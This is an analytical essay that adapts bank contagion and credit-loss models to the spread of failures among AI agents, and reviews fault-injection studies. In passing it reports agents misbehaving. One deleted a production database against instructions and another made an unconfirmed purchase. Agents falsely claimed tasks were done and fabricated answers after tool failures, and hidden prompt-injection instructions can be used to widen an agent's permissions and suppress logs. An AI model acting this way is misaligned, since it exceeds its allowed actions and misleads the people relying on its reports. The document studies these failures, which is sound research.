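# Measuring exposure and loss when failures spread among AI agents

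## Exposure, default and recovery in models of bank contagion

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or sending messages, with limited human review. Agents often work from one another's output, so a fault in one can cause a fault in the next. Banks depend on one another similarly, through loans, and economists have models that calculate how far one bank's failure spreads and how much it costs the others. These models use measurements of who owes whom how much, which banks default, and what share of their money creditors recover. The equivalent measurements are much less clear for AI agents, where what spreads is a wrong output, a corrupted record or a halted task.

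*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, already adapts the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan to calculate the expected harm from a single agent. But there is reason to be cautious about borrowing from finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole financial system or market, and adds that the structure of interactions in such a collapse probably occurs in no other domain.

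Suppose a company uses four agents. An extractor agent reads supplier documents and takes out the prices and terms. It feeds a pricing agent, which sets what the company charges its customers, and a reporting agent, which writes up the figures for managers. The pricing agent feeds an ordering agent, which places orders with suppliers. If the extractor agent stops, the pricing and reporting agents have nothing to work from. If it misreads a price and passes on the wrong figure, both of them carry on, and the error may lead the ordering agent, which never handled the document, to place a bad order.

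Calculating the damage as economists do for banks requires a size for each of the three connections, a rule for when an agent counts as failed, and a figure for how much of the damage someone can undo. For banks, the first two come from the balance sheet.

### Balance sheets and rounds of failure

A bank's assets are the things it owns, including the loans it has made. Its liabilities are its debts. The difference between the two is its equity, which belongs to the shareholders. When assets fall in value the debts stay where they are, so equity takes the loss first. Contagion models split both sides of the balance sheet into dealings with other banks and dealings with everybody else:

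equity = outside assets + loans to other banks − debts to other banks − outside debts

The exposure matrix is a table of the loans between banks, with one row and one column for each bank. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the sum that bank *i* has lent to bank *j*. Exposure means what one party stands to lose if another fails, and for banks it is this sum. Each loan appears twice in the banks' accounts, as an asset of the lender and as a debt of the borrower.

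Legally, a bank defaults when it misses a payment. Caccioli (2025) explains in *Understanding Financial Contagion* that models mostly treat a bank as failed when its losses exceed its equity, because selling everything it owns would then not cover its debts. Models also need a recovery rate, the share of a loan that the lender gets back after the borrower fails. If the recovery rate is 40%, the lender loses 60 on a loan of 100 to a failed bank.

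The simplest way to put these together is the Furfine algorithm, which takes its name from the economist Craig Furfine. Ferracci and Cimini (2021), in *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks*, set it out in three steps. One bank fails by assumption. Every bank that lent to it loses the part of the loan that it cannot recover. Any lender whose loss exceeds its equity then fails too, and a new round begins with that lender's own creditors. A bank may have lent to several failed banks, in which case the losses add up, and it fails once

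(1 − recovery rate) × (its loans to failed banks) > its equity

The process stops when a round produces no new failure.

Furfine (1999), in *Interbank Exposures*, ran a contagion model on real loans, which he inferred from payment records. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's large-value payment system, does not label which payments are loans. But a payment of $10 million from one bank to another on a Tuesday, followed by a return payment of $10,001,527.78 on the Wednesday, is recognisably an overnight loan at 5.5%. Furfine searched the records for February and March 1998 for such pairs, and so identified the unsecured overnight loans among 719 commercial banks, with the lender and borrower in each. For equity he used each bank's regulatory capital.

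Furfine had to take the recovery rate from elsewhere. One earlier study of failed banks put typical losses at about 40% of assets, while creditors of Continental Illinois, a large bank that failed in 1984, eventually lost about 5%. Furfine ran the simulation with both loss rates, and the choice can determine whether a lender survives. A bank with $15 of capital that has lent $100 to a failed bank loses $40 and fails at the higher rate, but loses $5 and survives at the lower one.

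With a 40% loss rate, the failure of the largest borrower brought down between two and six other banks, depending on the day, and these held at most 0.8% of the assets of all US commercial banks. Second rounds of failure were rare. With a 5% loss rate, the same failure brought down no other banks. The count reached 21 other banks, with just under 3.5% of the industry's assets, only at a loss rate of 100%. Furfine called the risk of contagion economically small, but described his estimate as a lower bound because overnight loans were only about 14% of the exposures between banks reported in their regulatory filings. His best data were on the size of each loan, but the result depended most on the loss rate, for which he relied on past failures.

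### Where the loss goes

The Furfine algorithm takes recovery as an input. Another approach calculates it from the failed bank's remaining assets. A chain of three banks is enough to show the difference.

Bank C has assets of 70 and owes bank B 60, so its equity is 10. B has its claim of 60 on C plus 10 of other assets, and owes bank A 50, so its equity is 20. A has equity of 40, and its assets include the claim of 50 on B. C then loses assets worth 46.

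C has 24 left and owes B 60. Its equity is gone, and it pays B the 24. B is therefore 36 short, which is more than its equity of 20, so B fails as well. B has 34 left, 24 from C and 10 of its own. If B pays out all of this, A receives 34 instead of 50 and loses 16, which A can absorb. The equity losses are 10 for C, 20 for B and 16 for A, for a total of 46, the amount that C lost at the start.

The recovery rates in that calculation, 40% for C's creditor (24 out of 60) and 68% for B's creditor (34 out of 50), came from the balance sheets and were not assumed. The calculation uses the clearing method from Eisenberg and Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001). Every bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, including the payments it receives from other banks. In a line of banks, one can start at C and work towards A. If A had also lent to C or borrowed from it, the payments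 could all depend on one another, and one would have to solve for them together. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that under mild conditions there is only one.

Their procedure for finding it starts with the assumption that every bank pays in full. It then identifies the banks that cannot, cuts their payments to what they have, shares those payments among the creditors in proportion to their claims, and checks again. It takes at most as many rounds as there are banks.

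The match between the total of 46 and the first shock holds in general, as Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016) prove in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*. In the sum of all the banks' equity, each loan between two banks counts once as an asset and once as a debt. These entries cancel as long as the lender values the loan at what the borrower actually pays. Only outside assets and outside debts remain, so total equity can fall only by the loss on outside assets, minus any part of that loss borne by outside creditors such as depositors.

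A loss of this kind is a conserved loss, because banks pass it on or share it but the total stays equal to the initial shock. Visentin and colleagues compare the banks to communicating vessels, in which water that overflows from one runs into the next and the total amount of water stays the same.

As a result, the pattern of loans has no effect on the total loss in the examples of Visentin and colleagues. They took a fragile bank that owed money to other banks, arranged the loans among four banks in three ways, and applied the same shock each time. In one arrangement three banks lost 2% of their equity each, and in each of the other two a single bank lost 6%. The loss to the system was 16% of total equity in all three. Merging the four balance sheets into one would have given the same total. Clearing can show which banks bear the loss, but it can't show a network increasing the loss, because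 the method rules that out by assumption.

Conservation depends on assuming that a failed bank hands over everything it has, immediately and at no cost. It does not hold under other common assumptions, in finance or elsewhere.

With a fixed recovery rate of 40%, B still gets 24 from C, but A now gets only 20 of the 34 that B holds, so A loses 30. The losses are 10, 20 and 30, for a total of 60. The extra 14 leaves B's balance sheet but reaches nobody in the model. It might represent lawyers' fees, or assets that B had to sell quickly at a bad price, but the model includes neither.

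A fixed recovery rate can also understate losses. At a rate of 95%, C would pay B 57 but has only 24, so someone outside the model would have to supply the missing 33. B would lose 3 and survive, A would lose nothing, and the total loss would be 13, far less than the shock. Furfine suggested reading such a simulation as including immediate support from the central bank, which expects that recoveries will eventually match those of the past.

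Bankruptcy costs break conservation in a more orderly way. In Rogers and Veraart's extension of clearing, one of the five models that Visentin and colleagues compare, a failed bank pays out only a fraction of what it has. If that fraction is one half, C pays 12 of its 24, B then has 22 and pays 11, and A loses 39, which brings total losses to 69. Money passing from C to A is halved at each of the two failures, so a longer chain of failures would destroy more of it.

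### Losses before anybody defaults

Under all the rules so far, a bank harms its creditors only by failing. C could lose nine-tenths of its equity without B recording a loss. Critics of these models think this is why the models find so little contagion in real data. *Leveraging the network* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) points out that regulators advise banks to keep their largest single exposure well below their equity. In a system that follows this advice, one failure will hardly ever cause another. Yet only about one-third of the losses from weakened counterparties in the crisis of 2007–2008 came from actual defaults. About two-thirds came from revaluation, as lenders marked down their claims on weakened borrowers. *Network Valuation in Financial Systems* (Barucca, Bardoscia and colleagues, 2016) quotes these figures from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking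 standards.

DebtRank is a contagion model that includes this effect. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, introduced it as a measure of how much of the economic value in a network the distress of one institution could affect. Its rule for passing on losses is linear. If a borrower loses 20% of its equity, each lender writes down its loan to that borrower by 20%. The write-down reduces the lender's own equity, so the lender's creditors write down their loans in turn. As a formula, with every loss expressed as a share of the bank's starting equity and never above 100%:

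loss of bank *i* = its share of the first shock + the sum over its borrowers *j* of (loan from *i* to *j* ÷ equity of *i*) × (loss of *j*)

If a smaller shock hits the three banks and C loses assets worth 2, a fifth of its equity, no bank fails. Under clearing or the Furfine algorithm, A and B lose nothing. Under DebtRank, B writes down its claim of 60 by a fifth and loses 12, which is 60% of its equity. A then writes down its claim of 50 by 60% and loses 30. The shock of 2 has led to total equity losses of 44 without any defaults. The multiple is this large because both loans in the example exceed the lender's equity, which regulators try to prevent.

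The table shows the equity losses under each rule when C loses 46, as in the original example. Under DebtRank, with no recovery after failure, the system loses all its equity.

| Rule | Bank C | Bank B | Bank A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg-Noe clearing | 10 | 20 | 16 | 46 |
| Fixed recovery of 95% | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Fixed recovery of 40% | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Clearing, with half of a failed bank's assets lost in bankruptcy | 10 | 20 | 39 | 69 |
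| DebtRank | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 |

Visentin and colleagues proved part of this ordering. For any network and any shock, clearing never gives a larger total loss than clearing with bankruptcy costs, and clearing with bankruptcy costs never gives a larger total loss than the later form of DebtRank. The original DebtRank let each bank pass on distress only once, and the later form removes that limit. They also ran the models on the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union for each quarter from the end of 2005 to 2015, applying a 1% fall in the value of all outside assets. Clearing produced no visible losses beyond the first shock, even in the quarters of the financial crisis. They conclude that clearing, a method designed for settling payments, does not suit stress tests.

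For 183 European banks between 2008 and 2013, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, found that the network multiplied a shock of 0.5% by a factor of between three in normal periods and six in the crisis. They also found what decides whether a shock dies out or grows until at least one bank fails. Divide every loan by the lender's equity, put the results in a matrix, and take the size of its largest eigenvalue, a single number that sums up how strongly the matrix magnifies what passes through it repeatedly. Below one, the shock fades. Above one, it grows. (A threshold of the same kind applies to the growth of errors among agents.)

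These factors are model outputs, not observed losses. The linear rule amounts to assuming that a bank that has lost 20% of its equity has a 20% chance of defaulting, and nobody derived that relationship from the record of defaults. Ferracci and Cimini point out that a loan pays in full unless the borrower defaults, so the all-or-nothing rule may be a better description of overnight loans. DebtRank fits longer loans, whose market value falls as default becomes more likely. The Basel Committee's figure is good evidence that revaluation matters, but it doesn't establish how steep the write-downs should be. The size of the shock also affects how much the models differ. When Visentin and colleagues varied it on one reconstructed network for 2010, the models gave roughly the same answer for shocks above about 3%, because most banks failed in the first round.

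### What money supplies

These models take nearly the same inputs. Barucca and colleagues wrote clearing, bankruptcy costs and DebtRank as versions of one equation, in which a loan's value is its face value times a number between zero and one that depends on the borrower's health. The models differ in how they calculate that number, but they use the same loans and balance sheets. Because every entry is a sum of money, these inputs supply four things at once.

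The size of each link is the sum lent. The buffer is equity, also a sum of money, so one can subtract a loss from it directly. A bank fails when losses have used up its buffer, so setting the threshold for failure requires no further judgement. Because A's and B's losses are in the same currency, one can add them and compare the total with the first shock. Battiston and colleagues describe DebtRank as having the precise meaning of an economic loss in dollars.

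The data these models need are usually incomplete, but researchers can estimate a missing amount of money because it has to fit with other amounts in the same accounts. Loans between individual banks, for example, are usually confidential. Bardoscia and colleagues knew only how much each of their 183 banks had lent and borrowed in total, so they generated 100 plausible networks that matched those totals. Ferracci and Cimini had individual loans from an Italian trading platform, but the banks were anonymous and the data did not include their equity. They estimated it using a different set of banks, in which equity and interbank lending rise closely together (a correlation of 0.94).

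Conservation, however, comes from the rule that a claim is worth exactly what the debtor pays, not from using a common unit. A model can drop that rule and still add up its losses. The totals in the table are all in the same currency, but four of the five differ from 46.

The connections in the network of four agents do not come with defined exposures, defaults or recoveries. A message log would show that the pricing agent used the extractor agent's output, but not how much the company stands to lose if that output is wrong. The pricing agent also has no equity for a wrong price to use up, so its failure has to be defined some other way. Bank C's creditors could divide its shortfall among themselves, whereas a misread price can reach both the pricing agent and the reporting agent in full. If one result is a bad order and the other is a false statement in a report to managers, the two losses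 are not measured in the same unit.

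## The credit-loss formula applied to a single AI agent

Banks also estimate losses one borrower at a time, without a network. Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, adapt this calculation to a single AI agent in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They propose counterparts for default, recovery and exposure.

### Expected loss on a loan

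In the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the expected loss on a loan is the product of three estimates:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the average share of borrowers with a given credit rating who default within a year. Loss given default is the share of the exposure that the bank will not get back, or one minus the recovery rate. Exposure at default is what the borrower will owe when it defaults, including any unused credit it is likely to draw before then.

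Suppose a company has drawn $60,000 of a $100,000 credit line, and the bank expects a company in trouble to draw half of the rest. The exposure at default is $80,000. With a 1% probability of default and a 60% loss given default, the expected loss is $480 a year.

Banks treat expected losses as a cost of lending and cover them through interest rates and by setting money aside. They hold capital against the much larger losses of a bad year. The Committee's formula sets this capital so that, in its model, a bank has a 0.1% chance of becoming insolvent within a year. Banks that estimate their own loss given default must use a figure for a recession, because collateral tends to lose value when more borrowers default.

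### Three factors for an agent

Nagaraj and Lee apply the formula to an episode, one bounded interaction such as a customer session, in which the agent takes up to *T* consequential actions. For any one kind of harm:

expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The first factor comes from a per-step hazard *h*, the probability that any one step is harmful. If *h* is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the agent gets through all *T* steps without harm with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore

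1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Severity given harm is the size of the damage times (1 − recoverability). Recoverability is the share of damage that someone detects in time and undoes. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it as the probability of timely detection times the probability of repair after detection. If these probabilities are 80% and 90%, recoverability is 72%, and 28% of the damage remains. Recoverability is zero for an irreversible action, such as an irrevocable payment.

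Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Permissions that an agent never normally uses can still add to exposure, because an attacker may use them. Nagaraj and Lee propose a "capability conversion factor" to convert these unused permissions into exposure, as banks do with undrawn credit lines, but they do not estimate its value. A credit line's contract limits how much a borrower can draw, but an attacker may also gain permissions that the company never knew the agent could obtain.

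Suppose the ordering agent in the four-agent company normally places orders of up to $20,000 and has unused permission for another $80,000, half of which an attacker would manage to use. Its blast radius is $60,000. If it takes 20 steps with a hazard of 1% each, the probability of a harmful action is 18.2%. If a harmful action damages 10% of the blast radius, and 28% of that damage is permanent, the expected harm is 18.2% × 10% × 28% × $60,000, or about $306 per episode.

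On a loan, exposure is in dollars and loss given default is a percentage, so their product is in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee's severity includes the magnitude of the damage, and multiplying a dollar magnitude by a dollar reach would be meaningless. The example avoids this by expressing the damage as a share of the agent's reach. In their simulation, Nagaraj and Lee keep the damage in dollars and use the blast radius as a multiplier.

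They also list which banking concepts carry over to agents. The main entries are:

| In banking | For agents | Does it carry over? | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of harmful action | Partly | Harmful actions are rare, and attackers change their methods |
| Loss given default | Severity given harm | Partly | An attacker can suppress logs and hinder repairs |
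| Exposure at default | Blast radius | Partly | Dormant permissions become active under attack |
| Product of the three | Expected harm | In structure | The three factors rise together |
| Inventory of models | Register of agents | Yes | Ranks agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius |
| Independent review of models | Trial attacks by an independent team | Partly | Real attackers adapt |
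| Diversification | Pooling many agents | No | Agents built on one model can fail together |
| Capital | Controls that contain the agent | No | Harms have no common unit, and some are irreversible |

The organisational practices carry over best. The formula's three factors carry over only partly, and one reason is the lack of data. A bank can estimate the probability of default from the past defaults of similar borrowers, but there is no comparable record of harmful actions by agents.

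### Does doubling the steps double the risk?

Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability of a harmful action "super-linearly" when *h* is small, which would mean that it more than doubles. This does not follow from their formula. With a hazard of 1%, the probability is 9.6% at 10 steps, 18.2% at 20 and 33.1% at 40, so each doubling of the steps less than doubles the risk. The same holds for any hazard above zero, because

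1 − (1 − *h*)^(2*T*) = [1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*] × [1 + (1 − *h*)^*T*]

The last bracket is the factor by which the risk grows. It is always below 2 but gets closer to 2 as the hazard shrinks. At 10 steps, it is 1.904 for a hazard of 1% and 1.999 for 0.01%. The average number of harmful actions, *h* × *T*, exactly doubles, but the risk does not, because the formula counts an episode with three harmful actions the same as an episode with one.

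The risk would more than double only if the hazard rose during the episode. If the hazard were 1% per step for the first ten steps and 2% per step for the next ten, the probability would rise from 9.6% after ten steps to 26.1% after twenty.

There is some evidence on whether this happens, but it concerns agents that fail to complete a task, not agents that do harm. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a constant hazard could explain why agents succeed less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks about a third as long. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on, because success rates decline more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard implies.

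*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve alone cannot support this conclusion. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easier ones, so the curve flattens even if the hazard within every task is constant.

Zhao instead compares the chance of succeeding at a task twice in a row with the chance of succeeding once at a task twice as long. The two are equal if the hazard is constant. If the agent does worse on the longer task, the hazard has risen on average. Zhao applied this test to public data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In an earlier release of the data, the results for the five frontier models were inconsistent with a constant or falling average hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The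 test also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with these data, and Zhao notes that the same pattern could appear if human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

One possible reason for a rising hazard is that agents build on their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) includes a manual review of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. Roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) appeared to fit this pattern. In some of these, the agent misjudged its progress from its own earlier output. The reviewers acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong was subjective.

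So Nagaraj and Lee's remark may be true of some real agents, but modeling it would require a hazard that changes from step to step.

### When one attack raises all three factors

In banking, wrong-way risk means that exposure to a borrower tends to grow as the borrower becomes more likely to default. Nagaraj and Lee expect this effect to be stronger with agents. An attacker who hides instructions in a document that an agent reads can make harmful actions more likely, obtain extra permissions, and suppress the logs that would reveal those actions. Hazard and blast radius then rise while recoverability falls.

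Multiplying the three averages gives the wrong answer in this situation. Suppose that in 99 of 100 sessions, the agent has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action, which would permanently lose 20% of the $10,000 it can reach. The expected harm in each of these sessions is $20. In the remaining session, an attack raises these figures to 50%, 80% and $50,000, so the expected harm is $20,000. The true average is about $220 per session, but multiplying the average probability (1.49%), the average share lost (20.6%) and the average amount within reach ($10,400) gives only about $32.

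Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3% of them. An attack raised the hazard of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut recoverability from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. By their formula, the higher hazard raises the probability of at least one harmful action in a session from 4.7% to 90.8%. They also included rare irreversible transfers, with a median size of $80,000, which were more likely under attack.

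The average loss was $1,775 per session, 2.1 times the $838 obtained by multiplying the averages. The 99.9% quantile, the loss that only one session in a thousand exceeded, was $373,084, 210 times the average loss. Among the 1% of sessions with the largest losses, 98% involved an attack.

Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters to illustrate the effect and did not estimate them from any real deployment, so the factor of 2.1 shows that wrong-way risk could be important but is not an estimate of its size. The simpler example, whose figures were also invented, gives a factor of about 7. The 98% follows almost directly from the inputs, because an attack makes each step 45 times as likely to be harmful and there are three times as many attacked sessions as sessions in the worst 1%.

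Any rare loss is large compared with its average, so the factor of 210 is less striking than it looks. The loan with an expected loss of $480 has a 99.9% quantile of $48,000, 100 times as much, even without wrong-way risk. The simulated quantile also applies to a single session, so a company that runs a thousand sessions a day would expect to exceed it about once a day, whereas the Basel figure of 99.9% refers to a bank's losses over a year.

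Banking regulation includes a correction for a related problem. The Basel Committee's *Internal models method for counterparty credit risk* requires banks that model their exposure on derivatives and similar contracts to multiply the result by 1.4, and supervisors can require a higher multiplier from a bank with particularly high wrong-way risk. A bank can ask to use its own estimate, with a minimum of 1.2, if it shows that the estimate captures how defaults move with market prices. This multiplier is a ratio of capital requirements, so it is not directly comparable to the 2.1 for average loss. To estimate such a multiplier for agents, a company would need records of how hazard, recoverability and reach change together in real attacks. Nagaraj and Lee consider this kind of estimation the main unsolved problem, partly because a competent attacker tries to make past frequencies a poor guide.

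### Separating failure from harm

Another version of the formula divides the loss differently. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write it as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × expected severity of harm

The middle factor is the chance that a failure gets past human oversight and causes harm. If an AI model approves a bad loan and a reviewer rejects it, the failure causes no harm. Nagaraj and Lee's formula includes human oversight partly in the number of steps between checks and partly in recoverability. Srivastava and Sah put the chance of stopping a bad output into one factor, and combine reach and any later recovery into severity.

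An agent's automation level is the highest of three scores, each from 0 to 1, for who makes the decision, how hard it is for a human to override it, and how slowly people detect failures. An agent that needs human approval for every decision would score 0.5 on the first scale, but its automation level would be 0.9 if people detected its failures slowly enough for it to score 0.9 on the third.

Their worked example, which also uses invented numbers, is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and a failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss is $1,275 per application. If human reviewers let through only 15%, the expected loss falls to $225.

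The formula depends on strong assumptions. Srivastava and Sah assume that every failed output that someone acts on causes harm, so they can replace the probability of harm with the probability that someone acts on the output. A company could measure the latter from its own logs, but the assumption is doubtful for small errors, such as a price that is wrong by a cent. They also assume that the failure rate does not depend on automation, though they acknowledge that a highly automated company might test its systems more, or less.

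Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after faulty software went live. They divide this loss by an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and by 0.9, the automation level they assign to the firm, and infer a failure probability of 0.98. But the loss from one disaster is not an expected loss, and an automation score is not a probability. The three factors are also hard to separate after a failure, because one observed loss cannot determine all of them.

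The formula has some data behind it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*, an abstract for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, applies the same decomposition to 203 finance incidents from a public database. It reports that the probability that a failure caused harm was 5.76 times as high for highly automated systems as for systems under human supervision (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 8.37).

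This supports the direction of the effect more than its size. The abstract describes automated keyword coding of the incidents, whereas Srivastava and Sah recommend expert coding and a sample of more than 500. Incident databases also overrepresent visible events. A failure that a reviewer catches may never be reported, which would make supervised systems look more harmful than they are and the ratio too low. Estimating the middle factor properly would require logs of near misses and a count of all systems in use, including those with no incidents.

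### From one agent to a pair

Both formulas give a figure for a single agent and leave out the connections between agents. The extractor agent in the four-agent company can read documents and write to a table of prices, so its own blast radius may be small. The ordering agent spends the money. If the extractor's blast radius included every order that might depend on its output, adding up the agents' expected harm would count the same bad order twice, once for the extractor and once for the ordering agent.

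Nagaraj and Lee model the spread of failures in a later chapter. They connect the agents at random and use the same transmission probability for every connection, without measuring any of them. Modeling the company's three connections would require estimates of how much more likely the pricing agent is to set a harmful price when the extractor has misread a document, how much more likely the reporting agent is to produce a false report after the same mistake, and how often a wrong price leads to a bad order. These estimates can't be derived from the hazard *h*, because it averages over good and bad inputs.

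## What counts as an agent's failure

To estimate how often one agent's failure causes another's, a company needs a rule for when an agent has failed. Banks have such a rule for borrowers. The Basel Committee's standards, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, put a borrower in default when it is more than 90 days late on any material debt to the bank, or when the bank considers the borrower unlikely to pay in full.

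The 90-day test gives a yes-or-no answer and a date. The other test leaves more to the bank's judgement, though the standards list signs of default, such as the borrower seeking bankruptcy protection. Banks must record which borrowers default, when, and in what circumstances. An economist who later builds a contagion model from these records had no say in what went into them. Banks that estimate their own default probabilities have an interest in how many defaults are counted, but they must use the same definition.

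A failure event is the observable condition under which an agent counts as having failed. It has to refer to a particular task, because agents have no payment dates to miss and can succeed after failing. The extractor agent in the four-agent company may misread one document and read the next correctly, whereas a bank in the Furfine algorithm fails only once.

### Halts, silent failures and wrong actions

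At least three kinds of event could count as an agent's failure. An agent can halt, as when the extractor agent crashes and delivers nothing. It can fail silently, as when the extractor passes on a misread price as if it were right. It can also take a wrong action in the world, as when the ordering agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100, whatever it then reports. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions two real cases of wrong actions. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

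Halts, silent failures and wrong actions each require a different method of detection. The next agent in line detects a halt when its input doesn't arrive, and a simple timer can log it. To find a silent failure, someone must compare the output with the original document or another reliable source. To find a wrong action, someone must check the order system or the bank account and know what the agent was allowed to do.

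The agent's own report is a poor substitute for these checks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims to have finished a task with the state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents designed to state explicitly when they are done, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. False claims of success were more common on easier tasks, because agents claimed to have finished after exploring very little.

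*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tests agents on computer-aided design, defines a silent-failure rate as the share of attempts in which the agent produces a valid solid shape and reports that it is done, but the shape fails at least one check. Attempts that produce an unusable shape, or in which the agent never claims to have finished, do not count as silent failures.

A single failure rate would hide differences that matter to whoever uses the output. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents tasks in which a tool failed. DeepSeek-V4 still got the right answer in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, so their failure rates were similar. But Claude Haiku 4.5 asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4. In the remaining runs, the agents admitted that the data were unavailable or gave no result,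 so the next agent could have noticed the failure.

### What happens when researchers break something

Most of the available failure rates come from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately break part of a system and count the outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four models on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, 2,100 runs in total. Depending on the model, 19–68% of runs ended in a correct answer and 6–26% in a fabricated one. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

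Fabrication was most common with truncated data of this kind, at 38.3% of runs. When the system refused access to a file, the agent fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed openly in 78.1%. To test whether the returned content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit refusal in 16.0%.

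They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. This is true in their data, but neither explains much of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication. Fault type accounted for 6.1% of it, and the choice of model for 3.8%.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports similar rates. Agents stated a value they did not have, or made up an excuse for not giving one, after 10–25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. Whether the tool's response flagged the failure had by far the largest effect. Adding a prompt sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by a factor of about ten. Kaynar and colleagues had less success with an instruction never to fabricate, which lowered the rate from 17.3% to 13.7% overall and did not help with truncated data. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

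Messages between agents can fail in the same ways as tools. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, using three models and three ways of connecting them. They dropped, delayed, replayed, altered or truncated messages, and 80.2% of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect ended in failure. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning work continued after the fault with no immediate rejection or stop.

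The 20.7% average combines very different faults. When a message arrived with required content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent. The figure was 26.3% when content was altered, and zero when the message that handed over the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. The average therefore depends on which faults Zhou and colleagues injected, and how often.

The share of failures that are silent also depends on how many failures are not silent. In one arrangement, a worker agent sent its evidence through a verifier to the agent that made the final decision. In another, the worker also sent the evidence directly. On matched runs, adding the direct line cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, while silent failures only fell from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore rose from 18.6% to 51.6% of all failures. A company that looked only at this share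 would wrongly conclude that the direct line had made silent failures more common.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether multi-agent systems noticed faults. The researchers injected 15 types of fault into three systems, each tested with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. Built-in mechanisms such as retries and format checks responded to at least 85% of faulty tool calls. But in MetaGPT, a chain of agents that write software, such mechanisms responded to false information in 5.5% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 42.2% with GPT-5.

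Jia and colleagues also report that the agents responded to every case of false information through their own reasoning. But they count accepting the information in full as a response, so this is not a detection rate. Of the tasks that MetaGPT had completed without the fault, it still completed 23% with the fault when using DeepSeek-V3 and 45% when using GPT-5.

A more capable model was not always safer. In Table-Critic, a system for answering questions about tables, one agent judges another's answers. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the other agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. The system kept only 6% of its earlier successes with GPT-5, which mostly followed the instruction, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often did not follow it.

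Faults did much less damage in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025), which tested two older models on scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With partial responses as the only fault, agents completed 97.5% of runs, whereas Kaynar and colleagues found correct answers in only 39.5% of runs with truncated data. This is probably mainly because Gupta's faults hit 15–20% of tool calls at random, while Kaynar and colleagues aimed each fault at a call the task needed, and truncated data stayed truncated if the agent tried again. Some of Gupta's comparisons also rest on very few runs. He names rate limits (a service refusing requests that come too fast) as the most harmful fault, with 93.75% of runs completed against 96.25% for a mixture of faults, but this is a difference of only two runs, with 80 runs of each.

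All these experiments estimate the chance of failure once a fault has occurred. Researchers set the frequency of faults, so the results cannot supply the per-step hazard in the credit-loss formula. To estimate that hazard, a company would need to know how often its own tools and messages fail.

### Beyond the success rate

Even without injected faults, two agents with the same success rate can differ in ways that affect everyone who depends on them. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

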